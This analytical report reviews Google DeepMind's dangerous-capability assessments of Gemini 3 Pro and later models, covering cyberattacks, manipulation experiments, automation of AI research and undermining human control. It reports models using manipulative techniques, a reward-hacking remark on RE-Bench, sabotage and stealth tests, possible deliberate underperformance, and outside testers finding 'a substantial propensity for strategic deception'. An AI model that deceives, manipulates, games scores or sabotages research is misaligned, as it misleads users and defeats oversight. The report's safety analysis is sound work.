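By July 2026, Google had added enhanced safeguards against cyber misuse even to one of its smaller models, Gemini 3.6 Flash, according to Help Net Security's *Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026). Google DeepMind (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a specialised model for finding security flaws, clearly beat Google's general Flash models at finding serious flaws in complex software such as the Chrome and Safari browsers. These results show that Google's models were becoming useful for work that Rodriguez and colleagues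 had described as slow and expensive. They do not show how close the model was to the critical level, because Google uses different tests for that.

The cyber chapter of Google DeepMind's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon has a separate section on elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google had covered this mostly in an appendix. Elicitation deserves its own section because tools and attempts probably matter even more for long attacks than for short exercises, since a long attack has more points at which a model can run out of steps.

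Even a model that completes a simulated attack may not be able to carry out a real one. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, wrote in its Frontier AI Trends Report that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed an attack on one of the institute's simulated networks. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself once it had access to the network. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because the simulations had no active defenders and did not penalise actions that would set off security alerts.

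If Google's simulations have no defenders, a model could complete all of them and still fail against a well-defended company. Gemini 3 Pro's failures would also be more reassuring, because a model that cannot complete an attack without opposition is unlikely to complete one against defenders. But this applies only to attacks that the model carries out alone. The failures are weak evidence of what a skilled person could have done with the model in November 2025.

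## Can Gemini 3 Pro manipulate people?

In an experiment with 610 people in the UK, Google DeepMind found that a short conversation with Gemini 3 Pro changed people's opinions more often than written arguments did. In November 2025, it judged that the effect was not close even to the alert threshold for manipulation. Because it published only relative effects, outsiders could not tell how many people had changed their minds. A much larger Google study in March 2026 reported those numbers for Gemini 3 Pro. They make the judgment plausible for a single conversation, but are weak evidence about months of use.

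### Harm from the method and harm from the result

A model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, reasonably resulting in severe additional harm. A model that changes opinions but not behavior doesn't reach this level, nor does one that succeeds only occasionally. The level covers effects on people who talk with the model themselves, not on people who read propaganda someone else used it to write. In November, Google did not name the contexts or say how large a change counts as substantial.

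Google based its threat model on *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines manipulation as persuasion that exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information, in a way likely to undermine a person's ability to decide for themselves. Typical techniques are fearmongering, gaslighting, social pressure and false promises. Rational persuasion, by contrast, relies on relevant facts and sound reasons.

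Manipulation damages a person's autonomy whatever they end up doing, which El-Sayed and colleagues call "process harm". "Outcome harm" results from the changed belief or behaviour, such as lost money, an injury or a weakened democracy. Rational persuasion can cause outcome harm too. In one of their examples, a model uses good arguments to convince someone to eat more healthily, and the person develops an eating disorder.

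Google measures both a model's propensity, which is how often it uses manipulative techniques, and its efficacy, which is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking with it. The verdict depends mainly on efficacy, because the framework is concerned with harm from the results of manipulation. The critical level is about misuse, and someone who wants to manipulate people can tell the model to do it, so what the model would do unasked matters less than whether the attempt works.

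### Chatbot against flashcards

Google recruited the 610 participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each participant rated how strongly they supported or opposed a position on an assigned topic. Some then discussed the topic with a chatbot over several turns, while the control group read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. Afterwards everyone rated the position again, and Google recorded whether they were willing to donate to a relevant cause or sign a petition.

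Google told the chatbot to persuade the person to adopt a particular position and gave it manipulative techniques that it could use or ignore. Google calls this the adversarial condition.

The adversarial condition had 421 people and the control group had 189. Google gives these figures "for each model", meaning Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, but they add up to 610, its total for the whole study. The two models may have shared one control group, with about 210 people talking to each model, or Google may have run a 610-person study for each model and given the total for only one. Google also tested several versions of Gemini 3 Pro, which may divide the participants further.

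On most measures, both models changed beliefs and behaviour significantly more than the flashcards did. Google found no significant difference between the two models. It did not publish the alert thresholds.

### What an odds ratio leaves out

Google reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. If flashcards change the minds of a share *p*₀ of people, and the odds ratio is *r*, the share for the chatbot is

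*p*₁ = *r* *p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀ + *r* *p*₀).

With an odds ratio of 3.5, a baseline of 1% becomes about 3%, a baseline of 10% becomes 28%, and a baseline of 50% becomes 78%. Depending on the baseline, the same ratio could mean that the chatbot persuades about two more people in every hundred, or 28 more.

Mowshowitz objected that two odds ratios in Google's chart, 3.44 and 3.57, could mean anything from almost no success to almost universal success. He assumed that Google did not want people to know the real figures. He was right about the arithmetic, but his suspicion about the motive looks weaker now because Google researchers published full counts for a later study of the same model.

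*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) described nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The experiments on public policy were closest to the November study, since participants could sign a petition and donate part of a small bonus. In the finance experiments, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake an extra bonus on their choice. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented food supplements and could give up part of their bonus for a trial.

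About a third of the participants read flashcards that argued for one side. Another third talked with Gemini 3 Pro after the researchers had given it a hidden goal and told it not to deceive. For the remaining third, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques.

The table shows the share of people who responded in each way, calculated from the published counts. A "strengthened" belief moved at least half of the remaining distance towards the end of the scale that the person already favoured. A "flipped" belief crossed the midpoint to the side that the model or the flashcards supported. The last column compares results for the model told to manipulate against results for the flashcards.

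| Topic and response | Flashcards | Model with hidden goal | Model told to manipulate | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened belief | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.46 |
| Policy: flipped belief | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.10 |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.34 |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 |
| Finance: strengthened belief | 17% | 42% | 49% | 4.76 |
| Finance: flipped belief | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.44 |
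| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.20 |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.52 |
| Health: strengthened belief | 58% | 50% | 59% | 1.04 |
| Health: flipped belief | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.42 |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | 1.07 |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.16 |

One of the finance ratios is 3.44, which corresponds to a rise from 35% to 65%. Mowshowitz also quoted a figure of 3.44, but the match is a coincidence.

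The odds ratios compare the model with flashcards, so they can mislead if the reader doesn't know how effective the flashcards were. When told to manipulate, the model strengthened beliefs in 59% of cases in health and 49% in finance. Yet the odds ratio was 4.76 in finance and only 1.04 in health, because the health flashcards were far more effective than the finance ones. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have found the health cards more appealing because they looked like reviews from a focus group.

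On public policy, the figures fit Google's verdict fairly well, because the critical level requires a substantial change in behaviour as well as belief. The model won over 49% of the people who had opposed its position, compared with 31% for the flashcards. That effect is noticeable, but a move from 49 to 51 on the scale counts as changing sides, so some of these changes may have been tiny. The share of people who donated rose only from 12% to 15%, which was not statistically significant.

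The finance results are less comforting. Nearly two thirds of the people whose choice the model tried to reverse moved most of their imaginary money to the other fund, and significantly more people staked their bonus. But they had only just heard of these funds, and an investor with real savings might be harder to persuade. Without knowing the alert threshold, nobody outside Google can tell how far below it such results would be. Google also hasn't explained whether the threshold accounts for how many people a manipulator could reach. Akbulut and colleagues note that small harms to individuals could add up to a large harm to society.

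The later study also gives a reason not to rely on British participants alone. Participants in India responded differently from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health experiments, participants in India strengthened their beliefs less often but were more willing to act.

### How often the model tries

In November, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when told to persuade someone and when only asked to help a simulated user reach a decision. Google gave no rates. Mowshowitz called this "maddening and alarming" and concluded that the real numbers must be pretty bad.

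Akbulut and colleagues later published rates for Gemini 3 Pro in the policy conversations. The model used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its responses when told to do so, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. In conversations with simulated users, the corresponding rates were 64.5% and 22.3%, and the rate was 1.9% when the model had no position to promote.

So the model rarely manipulates when its only task is to help, but does so much more often when it has a position to defend. The rate per response understates how many people encounter manipulation. Each conversation had at least five exchanges, and if the techniques were spread at random, an 8.8% rate would put at least one in 37% of five-response conversations.

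These rates are rough, because another language model did the counting. It was right on 95% of clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set chosen for its difficult cases. Akbulut and colleagues did not test Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they could not show how much more manipulative the newer model was.

More manipulation did not reliably make the model more successful. In the policy conversations, people were less likely to adopt the model's view when it appealed to fear or guilt, but more likely to when it disparaged some group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have turned to fear or guilt when a person was already resisting. Still, they support Google's decision to judge the model by efficacy. El-Sayed and colleagues had expected manipulative methods to make harmful outcomes more likely, but these results suggest that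 propensity is a weaker warning sign than that expectation implied.

For the November report, outside testers gave Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, to see how malicious users might exploit it. Using a classification model they had developed, they found that overtly harmful responses were rare. The test didn't measure whether the responses would convince anyone, and a count of overtly harmful responses could miss subtler manipulation.

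Other research on willingness is less favourable to Google. For *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, the research organisation FAR.AI told models to persuade a simulated user on 600 topics, ranging from cake to kidnapping, and used another model to check whether they tried. In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried almost every time on controversial topics and conspiracy theories. FAR.AI's follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that GPT and Claude had improved while Gemini had worsened. These results matter for safeguards, because a manipulator can't use a model that refuses, but they have little bearing on the critical level, which concerns ability.

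Mowshowitz pointed out that no outside group had tested efficacy, the measure Google relied on. Google also ran the 2026 experiments itself, but King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, announced that the company was releasing the materials others would need to run the same kind of study. The manipulation chapter of Google DeepMind's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on independent testing. The chapter is about fifteen pages long, roughly five times the length of the one for Gemini 3 Pro, and most of it covers the assessment against the critical level.

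### Too few people to compare two models

Mowshowitz thought Google's chart showed a real difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro in how much they changed people's beliefs. He argued that if the difference was not significant, the study was too small to rely on.

A rough calculation supports him. If 210 people talked with each model and about half of them changed their minds, the gap between the models would have to be at least 14 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If Google analysed strengthened and flipped beliefs separately, as in the later study, each comparison would include about half as many people, and the gap would have to be about 19 points. Even with 421 people per model in each comparison, it would have to be about 10 points.

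A moderate improvement could therefore easily have escaped notice. Mowshowitz noticed that Gemini 3 Pro did worse than its predecessor at getting people to act, and wondered whether it had refused to try, but chance could also explain the result.

The verdict does not depend on this comparison, because a study can show that a model is far below a threshold even if it can't rank that model against another. But Google also uses these tests to judge whether the next model might reach the critical level, which requires measuring how fast the ability is growing. The 2026 policy experiments had about 1,200 people in each condition, enough to detect much smaller differences, but they covered only one model.

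### Ordinary persuasion or manipulative techniques

In the November study, Google changed two things at once by telling the model to persuade people and giving it manipulative techniques. Mowshowitz objected that nobody could tell how much the techniques had contributed. The combination makes sense for a safety test, because a real manipulator would use every method available. But the source of the effect matters for safeguards, because a developer can try to train a model not to gaslight people but can't sensibly stop it from making good arguments.

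Akbulut and colleagues largely answered this objection by testing the model with and without instructions to manipulate. The instructions made no significant difference in nine of twelve comparisons, including all four on public policy, but they made the model more effective at changing beliefs about health and at strengthening beliefs about finance. Most of the model's effect on public policy beliefs therefore seems to have come from ordinary persuasion. The test did not fully separate persuasion from manipulation, because the model sometimes used manipulative techniques without being instructed to.

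Some of the chatbot's advantage over flashcards may come from the conversational format. People have to pay attention to a conversation, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that in the finance experiments it may have helped participants engage with the details. Comparing the chatbot with one that had no position to promote would have shown how much the format contributed, but Google used such a chatbot only with simulated users.

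### Months of use

Mowshowitz also doubted that the experiment resembled the real danger. The participants had never used this chatbot before, talked with it briefly and knew that they were in a study. He quoted a joke by Peter Barnett about a person who is sure that no AI could manipulate them but plans to let one write their emails, manage their schedule and give them life advice.

El-Sayed and colleagues at Google had raised the same concern. They gave long interactions as one reason to treat AI persuasion as a new kind of risk, because influence could build up in steps too small to notice. They also argued that trust and personal knowledge make manipulation easier. For example, a model that knows a user is prone to anxiety could frighten that person more effectively.

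The 2026 study does not fill this gap, because participants gave their final answers right after the conversation and it did not measure how long the changes lasted. Akbulut and colleagues did not study highly personalised manipulation, vulnerable people, or settings such as companionship and romance. For ethical reasons they also could not cause real harm, so Google still has to use results about petitions and small bonuses to estimate the risk of severe harm. King listed deeply held beliefs, audio, video, images and AI agents as subjects for further work, but not long-term use.

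A short experiment could overstate the danger, since people may give up a view about an unfamiliar investment fund more easily than one they have held for years. It could also understate the danger, since a stranger has less influence than a trusted adviser. The results therefore don't establish an upper limit on how much Gemini 3 Pro could manipulate someone who had confided in it every day for a year.

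## Can Gemini 3 Pro automate or speed up AI research?

In November 2025, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro could neither replace a team of AI researchers nor substantially speed up AI progress. As evidence, it published the model's score on five short engineering tasks. These tasks leave out most of what a research team does, and the model scored well below the bar Google set, so it is very plausible that the model couldn't replace a team. The score is weaker evidence that the model couldn't substantially speed up progress, because a model can make researchers faster without being able to do their jobs.

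### Replacing researchers or helping them

Google has two critical levels for machine learning research and development (ML R&D). A model reaches Automation Level 1 if it can do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. It reaches Acceleration Level 1 if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and this has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past.

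"Any team" could mean at least one team or every team, and Google doesn't say which. A model might replace the team with the most routine work long before it could replace them all. In version 3 of the framework, Google DeepMind warns that someone with access to such a model and enough computing power could soon build AI far more capable than the other critical levels describe. That danger fits better with "every team".

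The automation level depends on what a model can do, but a model reaches the acceleration level only after people have used it to speed up AI research. A new model could be capable of transforming research and still fall below the acceleration level because hardly anyone has used it yet. Progress has already sped up by the time a model reaches that level, so a useful warning has to come earlier. Google doesn't say what the historical rate of progress is or how large an increase over it counts as substantial.

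Four threat models motivate these levels. Automated research could make it easier for malicious actors to develop dangerous AI. Developers could come to rely on AI assistants they have no good reason to trust, and these assistants could subtly corrupt the systems they help build. A large gap in automation between countries or companies could concentrate economic power or destabilise international relations. Finally, AI could improve faster than the people and institutions overseeing it can respond.

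Most of these scenarios involve actors with large resources, whereas the CBRN level is about people with few. Partly for this reason, Google recommends stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. On a scale from RAND, an American research institute, it recommends security level 3 for acceleration and level 4 for automation, compared with level 2 for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

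### Sixteen attempts at each task

Google measured progress towards both levels with the Research Engineering Benchmark, or RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024. It consists of seven machine learning tasks that take a human engineer several hours each. In Optimize LLM Foundry, for example, the model has to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model. In the Scaling Law Experiment, it has to use small training runs to predict the best settings for a much larger one.

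Google DeepMind left out two tasks that need internet access: fine-tuning GPT-2, an old language model, to answer questions, and building software that helps a model solve programming problems in Rust. It ran the remaining five with METR's scaffold, the software through which the model acts, and changed the scaffold very little.

The model had 32 hours for each task, split into 16 attempts of two hours. This split suits tasks where a model either finds a good idea quickly or gets stuck. It is a disadvantage on tasks that need more than two hours of sustained work, as most real research projects do.

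Google compared each result with a human-written solution, which scores 1. To estimate the best score the model would achieve in 16 attempts, Google ran the model 24 times and used a statistical method called bootstrapping. A computer draws 16 of the 24 runs at random, keeps the best score, and repeats this many times.

This method gives a rare success a lot of weight. Suppose the model gets an unusually high score in only one of the 24 runs. Bootstrapping normally puts each run back before drawing the next, so the chance that a sample of 16 includes the high score is

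1 − (23/24)^16 ≈ 0.49.

If the other 23 runs all score 0.5 and the best one scores 1.5, the average over many samples is about 0.99. The plain average of the 24 runs is only 0.54. The estimate would also be very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval stretching from 0.5 to 1.5. (Google doesn't specify whether it put the runs back. If it didn't, the high score would appear in two thirds of the samples.)

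Counting only the best attempt is reasonable when a laboratory can tell which attempt is best, as when it times sixteen versions of a script and keeps the fastest. In the Scaling Law Experiment, the model has no access to its scores and therefore can't pick its best answer, so Google used the average of all the runs.

Keeping the best score can also reward luck. In one RE-Bench run, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that it had time to call the scoring tool once more and "perhaps get a lucky low validation loss". Validation loss measures a model's errors on data held back from training, and it can vary by chance. Google lists this as an example of reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing the task better. Here it would make the model look more capable than it is, which is safer than underestimating it when testing for dangerous capabilities.

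### A score of 1.04

Gemini 3 Pro scored roughly twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on Optimize LLM Foundry and the Scaling Law Experiment, and about the same on the other three tasks. The gain on the Scaling Law Experiment is more convincing, because a few lucky runs affect an average much less than a maximum.

Google described the overall score as "substantially below the alert threshold" but stated neither the average nor the threshold. Three months later, the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card gave Gemini 3 Pro's average as 1.04, which means it did slightly better on average than the human-written solutions.

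Gemini 3 Pro's average score of 1.04 doesn't mean it is as good as a human researcher. Most of the scores come from the best of sixteen attempts, and an average over five tasks can hide serious weaknesses. A model that scored 2 on two tasks and 0.4 on the other three would also average 1.04. Still, the average is surprisingly high for a result that Google used as evidence of limited ability.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested in Deep Think mode, averaged 1.27. On Optimize LLM Foundry, it cut the script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, half the human solution's 94 seconds. Google still placed the model below the alert threshold. If the threshold applies to the same average and Google hadn't changed it since November, the threshold must be higher than 1.27.

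A high threshold is defensible for the automation level. Each RE-Bench task has a clear goal and a score that a computer can calculate, but a research team also has to decide which questions are worth asking, keep a project going for months and work out why an expensive training run failed. A model could beat the human solution on all five tasks and still be unable to do any of those things. It might also be too expensive to qualify, since the automation level requires costs comparable to the team's. Google published no costs for these runs.

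But an alert threshold is supposed to give early warning. Gemini's average rose by 0.23 between the two assessments, although Deep Think's extra computing may account for part of that. Without knowing the threshold, outsiders can't tell whether another gain of that size would set off the alert.

### From automation to acceleration

Google had no separate test for acceleration. Its argument that Gemini 3 Pro was below this level, with the unstated steps filled in, goes like this:

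1. RE-Bench covers a narrow part of what AI researchers do.
2. A model that could substantially speed up AI research as a whole would do very well on this part.
3. Gemini 3 Pro did not do well enough, because it scored below the alert threshold for automation.
4. Therefore, Gemini 3 Pro cannot substantially speed up AI progress.
5. If it cannot do this, nobody has used it to do so, and it is below the acceleration level.

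The last step is sound. The trouble lies in steps 2 and 3.

Step 2 leaves out the possibility that a model helps mainly with work that RE-Bench doesn't cover, such as finding bugs in a large codebase, preparing data or summarising the results of a hundred experiments. The narrower the benchmark, the more of this work it might miss. Google considers the narrowness reassuring because doing well on a few tasks is easier than doing well on all of them. That reasoning is right about whether a model can do everything a researcher does, but a model can save researchers a lot of time without doing everything.

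Step 3 uses a threshold meant for a different question. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the work in a research project instantly, while people do the rest at their usual speed. The project then goes

1 / (1 − *s*)

times as fast. If AI does half of the work on every project, research goes twice as fast, though no team has been replaced. If it does a fifth, research goes 1.25 times as fast. A score too low for automation is therefore compatible with a large acceleration.

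Gemini 3 Pro's RE-Bench results are equally compatible with a large speedup in AI research and with almost none, because the benchmark measures what a model achieves alone, not how much time a researcher saves by using it. Researchers spend much of their time waiting for training runs to finish, and a model that writes perfect code in seconds doesn't shorten that wait.

Google DeepMind had already recognised part of this problem in the framework, where it expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". It gives this as a reason for recommending weaker security at the acceleration level than at the automation level. We can learn little about such systems by testing a single model in a general-purpose scaffold.

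### Evidence from inside Google

Google has much better evidence than a benchmark, namely information about its own progress at speeding up research. For most risks, it needs cautious tests because it has to assume that outsiders may put more effort into getting dangerous work out of a model than its own testers do. In the framework, Google argues that AI research is different because it doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into this than it does itself. It may therefore use the information about its own progress to judge whether a model is near a critical level, and may even base the alert threshold on it instead of on test scores.

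Google employs the researchers whose work the automation level describes, so it can observe whether Gemini helps them, which it can't do with terrorists. It could compare how long similar projects took before and after its staff began using a model, or record which tasks they now leave to it. This evidence would have its own flaws, since a project can also go faster because the team has more computers or more people, but it would bear directly on whether research has sped up.

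Google DeepMind presented no evidence of this kind for Gemini 3 Pro. The framework permits such evidence but doesn't require it, and Google may have considered it privately. It may also have commercial reasons to keep the speed of its research secret. Still, the acceleration level concerns what has already happened, and Google based its verdict entirely on what the model could do on a benchmark.

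Acceleration is harder to assess at launch, when the assessment is due, because the company has little experience of how the finished model affects its research. But its staff can start using the model before the public does, so any acceleration could begin before the assessment is complete. A later assessment of the same model would provide better evidence about the acceleration level.

In version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, Google DeepMind kept the option of using evidence about its own research. It also said that it may base the alert thresholds for all critical levels on expert assessments and other information as well as test results.

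### Sabotage

Neither critical level directly measures the danger that an AI assistant corrupts the research it helps with. A model could corrupt research while automating only a small part of the work, if people trusted that part.

Unnamed outside testers examined for Google whether Gemini 3 Pro could cause a catastrophe by sabotaging the development of later AI systems while doing research tasks on its own. They found it better at sabotage than earlier Gemini models, but it did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage that took several steps. They concluded that, when used inside Google, it was unlikely to be able to cause catastrophic harm in this way without human help. Google's own experts agreed.

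Google DeepMind published no success rates, so the size of the increase is unknown. Inconsistency is more reassuring here than in the cyber exercises, because a saboteur inside a company risks discovery with each failed attempt, while a cyber attacker could keep trying in private. How much this protects the company depends on whether people or monitoring software would notice the failures, and so on the model's stealth, which Google tested separately. The finding also concerns only ability, and a model capable of sabotage might never attempt it.

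### Later models

Google did not run a full new assessment for every later model. In July 2026, it released Gemini 3.6 Flash, a smaller model that was much better at engineering than Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to the model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), it scored 63.9% on MLE-Bench, a test of machine learning engineering, compared with 42.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On DeepSWE, a test of long software projects, it scored 49%, compared with 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

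Google nevertheless concluded that Gemini 3.6 Flash had not materially improved in the framework's domains, and relied on the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It acknowledged that Gemini 3.6 Flash "excels at agents and coding" but gave no RE-Bench score. RE-Bench tests machine learning engineering, so this needed more explanation. The model may well have remained below both critical levels, but a gain of 21 percentage points on a closely related test was a good reason to check.

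Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon includes a holistic assessment of the risks from AI research, about five pages long, in addition to the assessment against the critical levels. Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also that AI was starting to automate some components of the work, with people still involved.

The finding on acceleration supports the verdict on Gemini 3 Pro better than RE-Bench did. If AI had not significantly sped up the whole research process by October 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had presumably not done so eleven months earlier.

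The partial automation is a reason not to rely on that reassurance for long. Under the simple formula above, raising AI's share of the work from zero to 50% doubles the speed of research, and raising it from 50% to 90% makes research another five times as fast. Most of the acceleration would come late, as AI took over the last of the work done by people.

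## Could Gemini 3 Pro undermine human control?

Google DeepMind concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro was very unlikely to cause severe harm by working against human control. It argued that the model was too poor at understanding its own situation and avoiding oversight to succeed, not that it would never try. This argument is plausible, but outside reviewers found serious gaps in it when Google made it for an earlier model. Within a year, a newer Gemini model passed nearly all the tests of these abilities.

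### Two levels of instrumental reasoning

Instrumental reasoning means working out which steps would help reach a goal. A model good at this might conclude that escaping oversight would help with many goals, which is presumably why Google named its two misalignment levels after this ability.

A model reaches Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 if its reasoning gives it so much situational awareness and stealth that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". It reaches Level 2 if Google can't detect or rule out that risk even while monitoring the model's relevant outputs, including any scratchpad where it writes out its reasoning before answering. Monitoring might therefore be enough to contain a model that has reached only Level 1. Google didn't assess Gemini 3 Pro separately for Level 2, because a model below Level 1 is also below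 Level 2.

Both definitions depend on what Google can rule out. Even a harmless model could reach Level 1 if Google had no good grounds for ruling out a loss of control. Google therefore needed a positive argument that Gemini 3 Pro could not seriously undermine control before it could say the model had not reached Level 1.

### The argument from inability

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind had made such an argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. It addressed scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues objectives its developer did not intend. It is hard to prove that a model has no such objectives, so they tried to show that the model could not cause severe harm even if it had them.

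By Google DeepMind's account, they expected severe harm to come from three kinds of sabotage: of code, of research and of decisions. They argued that a model would need two abilities for this, basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, restated the argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Let *H* stand for severe harm from scheming, *A* for enough situational awareness and *S* for enough stealth:

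If *H*, then *A* and *S*.
Not *A*, or not *S*.
Therefore, not *H*.

The argument is valid, and it requires the model to lack only one of the two abilities. The first premise is false if a scheming model could cause severe harm without one of them, and the second is false if the model has both. The tests don't support the second premise if they fail to reveal what the model can do, for example because they cover the wrong skills, the model has better tools in real use, or it deliberately underperforms.

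The argument doesn't quite match the definition of Level 1. Phuong and colleagues set their threshold at top human-level stealth, but Level 1 requires only enough stealth to get around basic oversight. A model could probably do that long before it matched the best human deceivers. The difference didn't matter for Gemini 3 Pro if it fell short of the lower threshold. But a model between the two thresholds could reach Level 1 while Google still argued that it couldn't cause severe harm.

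### Does severe harm require stealth?

Barrett and five colleagues each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing the safety case, with little input from Google. They praised Google for publishing its tests and for being unusually open about its argument's structure and some of its weaknesses, but they found little support for the first premise.

The claim about stealth is based on a comparison with employees. Phuong and colleagues reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill to do the same. They described their evidence as threat modelling and examples, but Barrett and colleagues found no formal threat modelling or worked examples in the paper and called the reasoning an "intuitive analogy".

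The reviewers also offered two counter-examples. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases, a single change went through a privileged channel and the ordinary checks failed, without any skill at deception being required.

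Only one of these cases meets the reviewers' own standard for severe harm. Phuong and colleagues had not defined the term, so Barrett and colleagues defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the $1 billion threshold.

Both cases were also accidents. Companies make a huge number of software changes, so a disaster caused by one of them doesn't show that a saboteur could cause one at will. A saboteur would have to find a sufficiently damaging change and get it past the reviewers, which takes some stealth, though perhaps not as much as the best human deceivers have. The saboteur might also have to succeed only once. Phuong and colleagues' premise is therefore too strong. A weaker version, that a model usually has to hide serious sabotage to complete it, is much easier to defend.

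An AI may also need less stealth than a person in the same position. It works faster, and it can produce more than people have time to check. Many copies of a model can fail in the same way at once, and people who have come to trust a system may check its work less carefully.

How much this matters depends on what the model can access. A model that drafts research notes has far fewer chances to cause a disaster than one that changes software on billions of phones. Google's safety case covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers couldn't tell whether that meant a few teams or the whole company, which has roughly 185,000 employees and makes products such as Android and Chrome.

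### The test scores

For the second premise, Google relied on two sets of tests from Phuong and colleagues' paper. The stealth challenges test whether a model can pursue a forbidden objective without raising suspicion. In one, Google tests whether a model working in customer support can break the rules of the job without being caught. The situational awareness challenges test whether a model can reason about itself as an agent in a particular environment and act on its conclusions. In one, the model has to notice that its own settings prevent it from completing its task.

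Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of the 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of the 4 stealth challenges when given 50 attempts at each. Google DeepMind described its performance as broadly similar to that of the Gemini 2.5 models. The model made notable gains on two situational awareness challenges. The only clear change in stealth was a much lower score on a challenge called Oversight Pattern.

Google doesn't explain this drop. If each attempt either passes or fails, 50 attempts measure a success rate to within about 14 percentage points, so a large drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The newer model may have lost a skill. Or it may have approached the task differently or refused it, in which case its score would be poor evidence of what it could do.

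The number of stealth tests is also unclear. Google mentions five when describing the threat model, but four in the methods and results. If there was a fifth test, Gemini 3 Pro solved either 20% or 40% of them, not 25%. Google also doesn't say what score counts as solving a challenge, or how many a model would have to solve to reach Level 1. So the results show that Gemini 3 Pro failed most of the tests, but not how close it came to Level 1.

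To judge how much such failures prove, Barrett and colleagues asked whether the results would be more likely if Google's claim were true than if it were false. For evidence *E* and claim *C*, the strength of the evidence is the ratio

P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*).

They considered the probabilities too subjective to publish and gave grades in words instead. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they found moderate support for the claim that the model did not reliably show the tested skills, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the stealth and situational awareness that matter in real use.

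Here is an example, with invented numbers, of why the difference matters. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a model has dangerous stealth, and that a model without it would fail the tests 95% of the time. If a model with dangerous stealth would fail only 10% of the time, a failure reduces your estimate from 20% to about 3%. If it would fail half the time, because the tests miss many situations where it could use its skill, a failure reduces your estimate only to about 12%.

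The reviewers thought the tests miss a lot. The situational awareness challenges cover a narrow range of behaviour, and the stealth challenges overlap, so four failures are weaker evidence than four independent failures. In real use, a model might also have tools and accumulated information that it lacked in the tests. Gemini 3 Pro faced tests from the same paper and got similar scores, so these criticisms largely apply to it too.

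### Deception in limited circumstances

Unnamed outside testers examined what Gemini 3 Pro tends to do, rather than what it can do. They put it in situations where it could gain an advantage through deception, scheming or sabotage. Some tests measured whether it would deceive a user or developer about its own actions. Others simulated AI research inside a company and measured whether it would sabotage the work when nobody was monitoring it.

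The testers found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google DeepMind did not describe the circumstances or say how often the model deceived people. It also did not say whether the model tried to sabotage the simulated research.

Google's own experts reviewed the evaluations and accepted that the deception could occur in real use, in rare situations where the model works as an agent, and that it could affect "user experience". But they considered severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness.

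Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether Google used the original safety case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or meant it only as research. With Gemini 3 Pro, Google used the same argument from inability to explain why an unfavourable finding from outside testers did not indicate a severe risk, so the weaknesses in that argument matter more.

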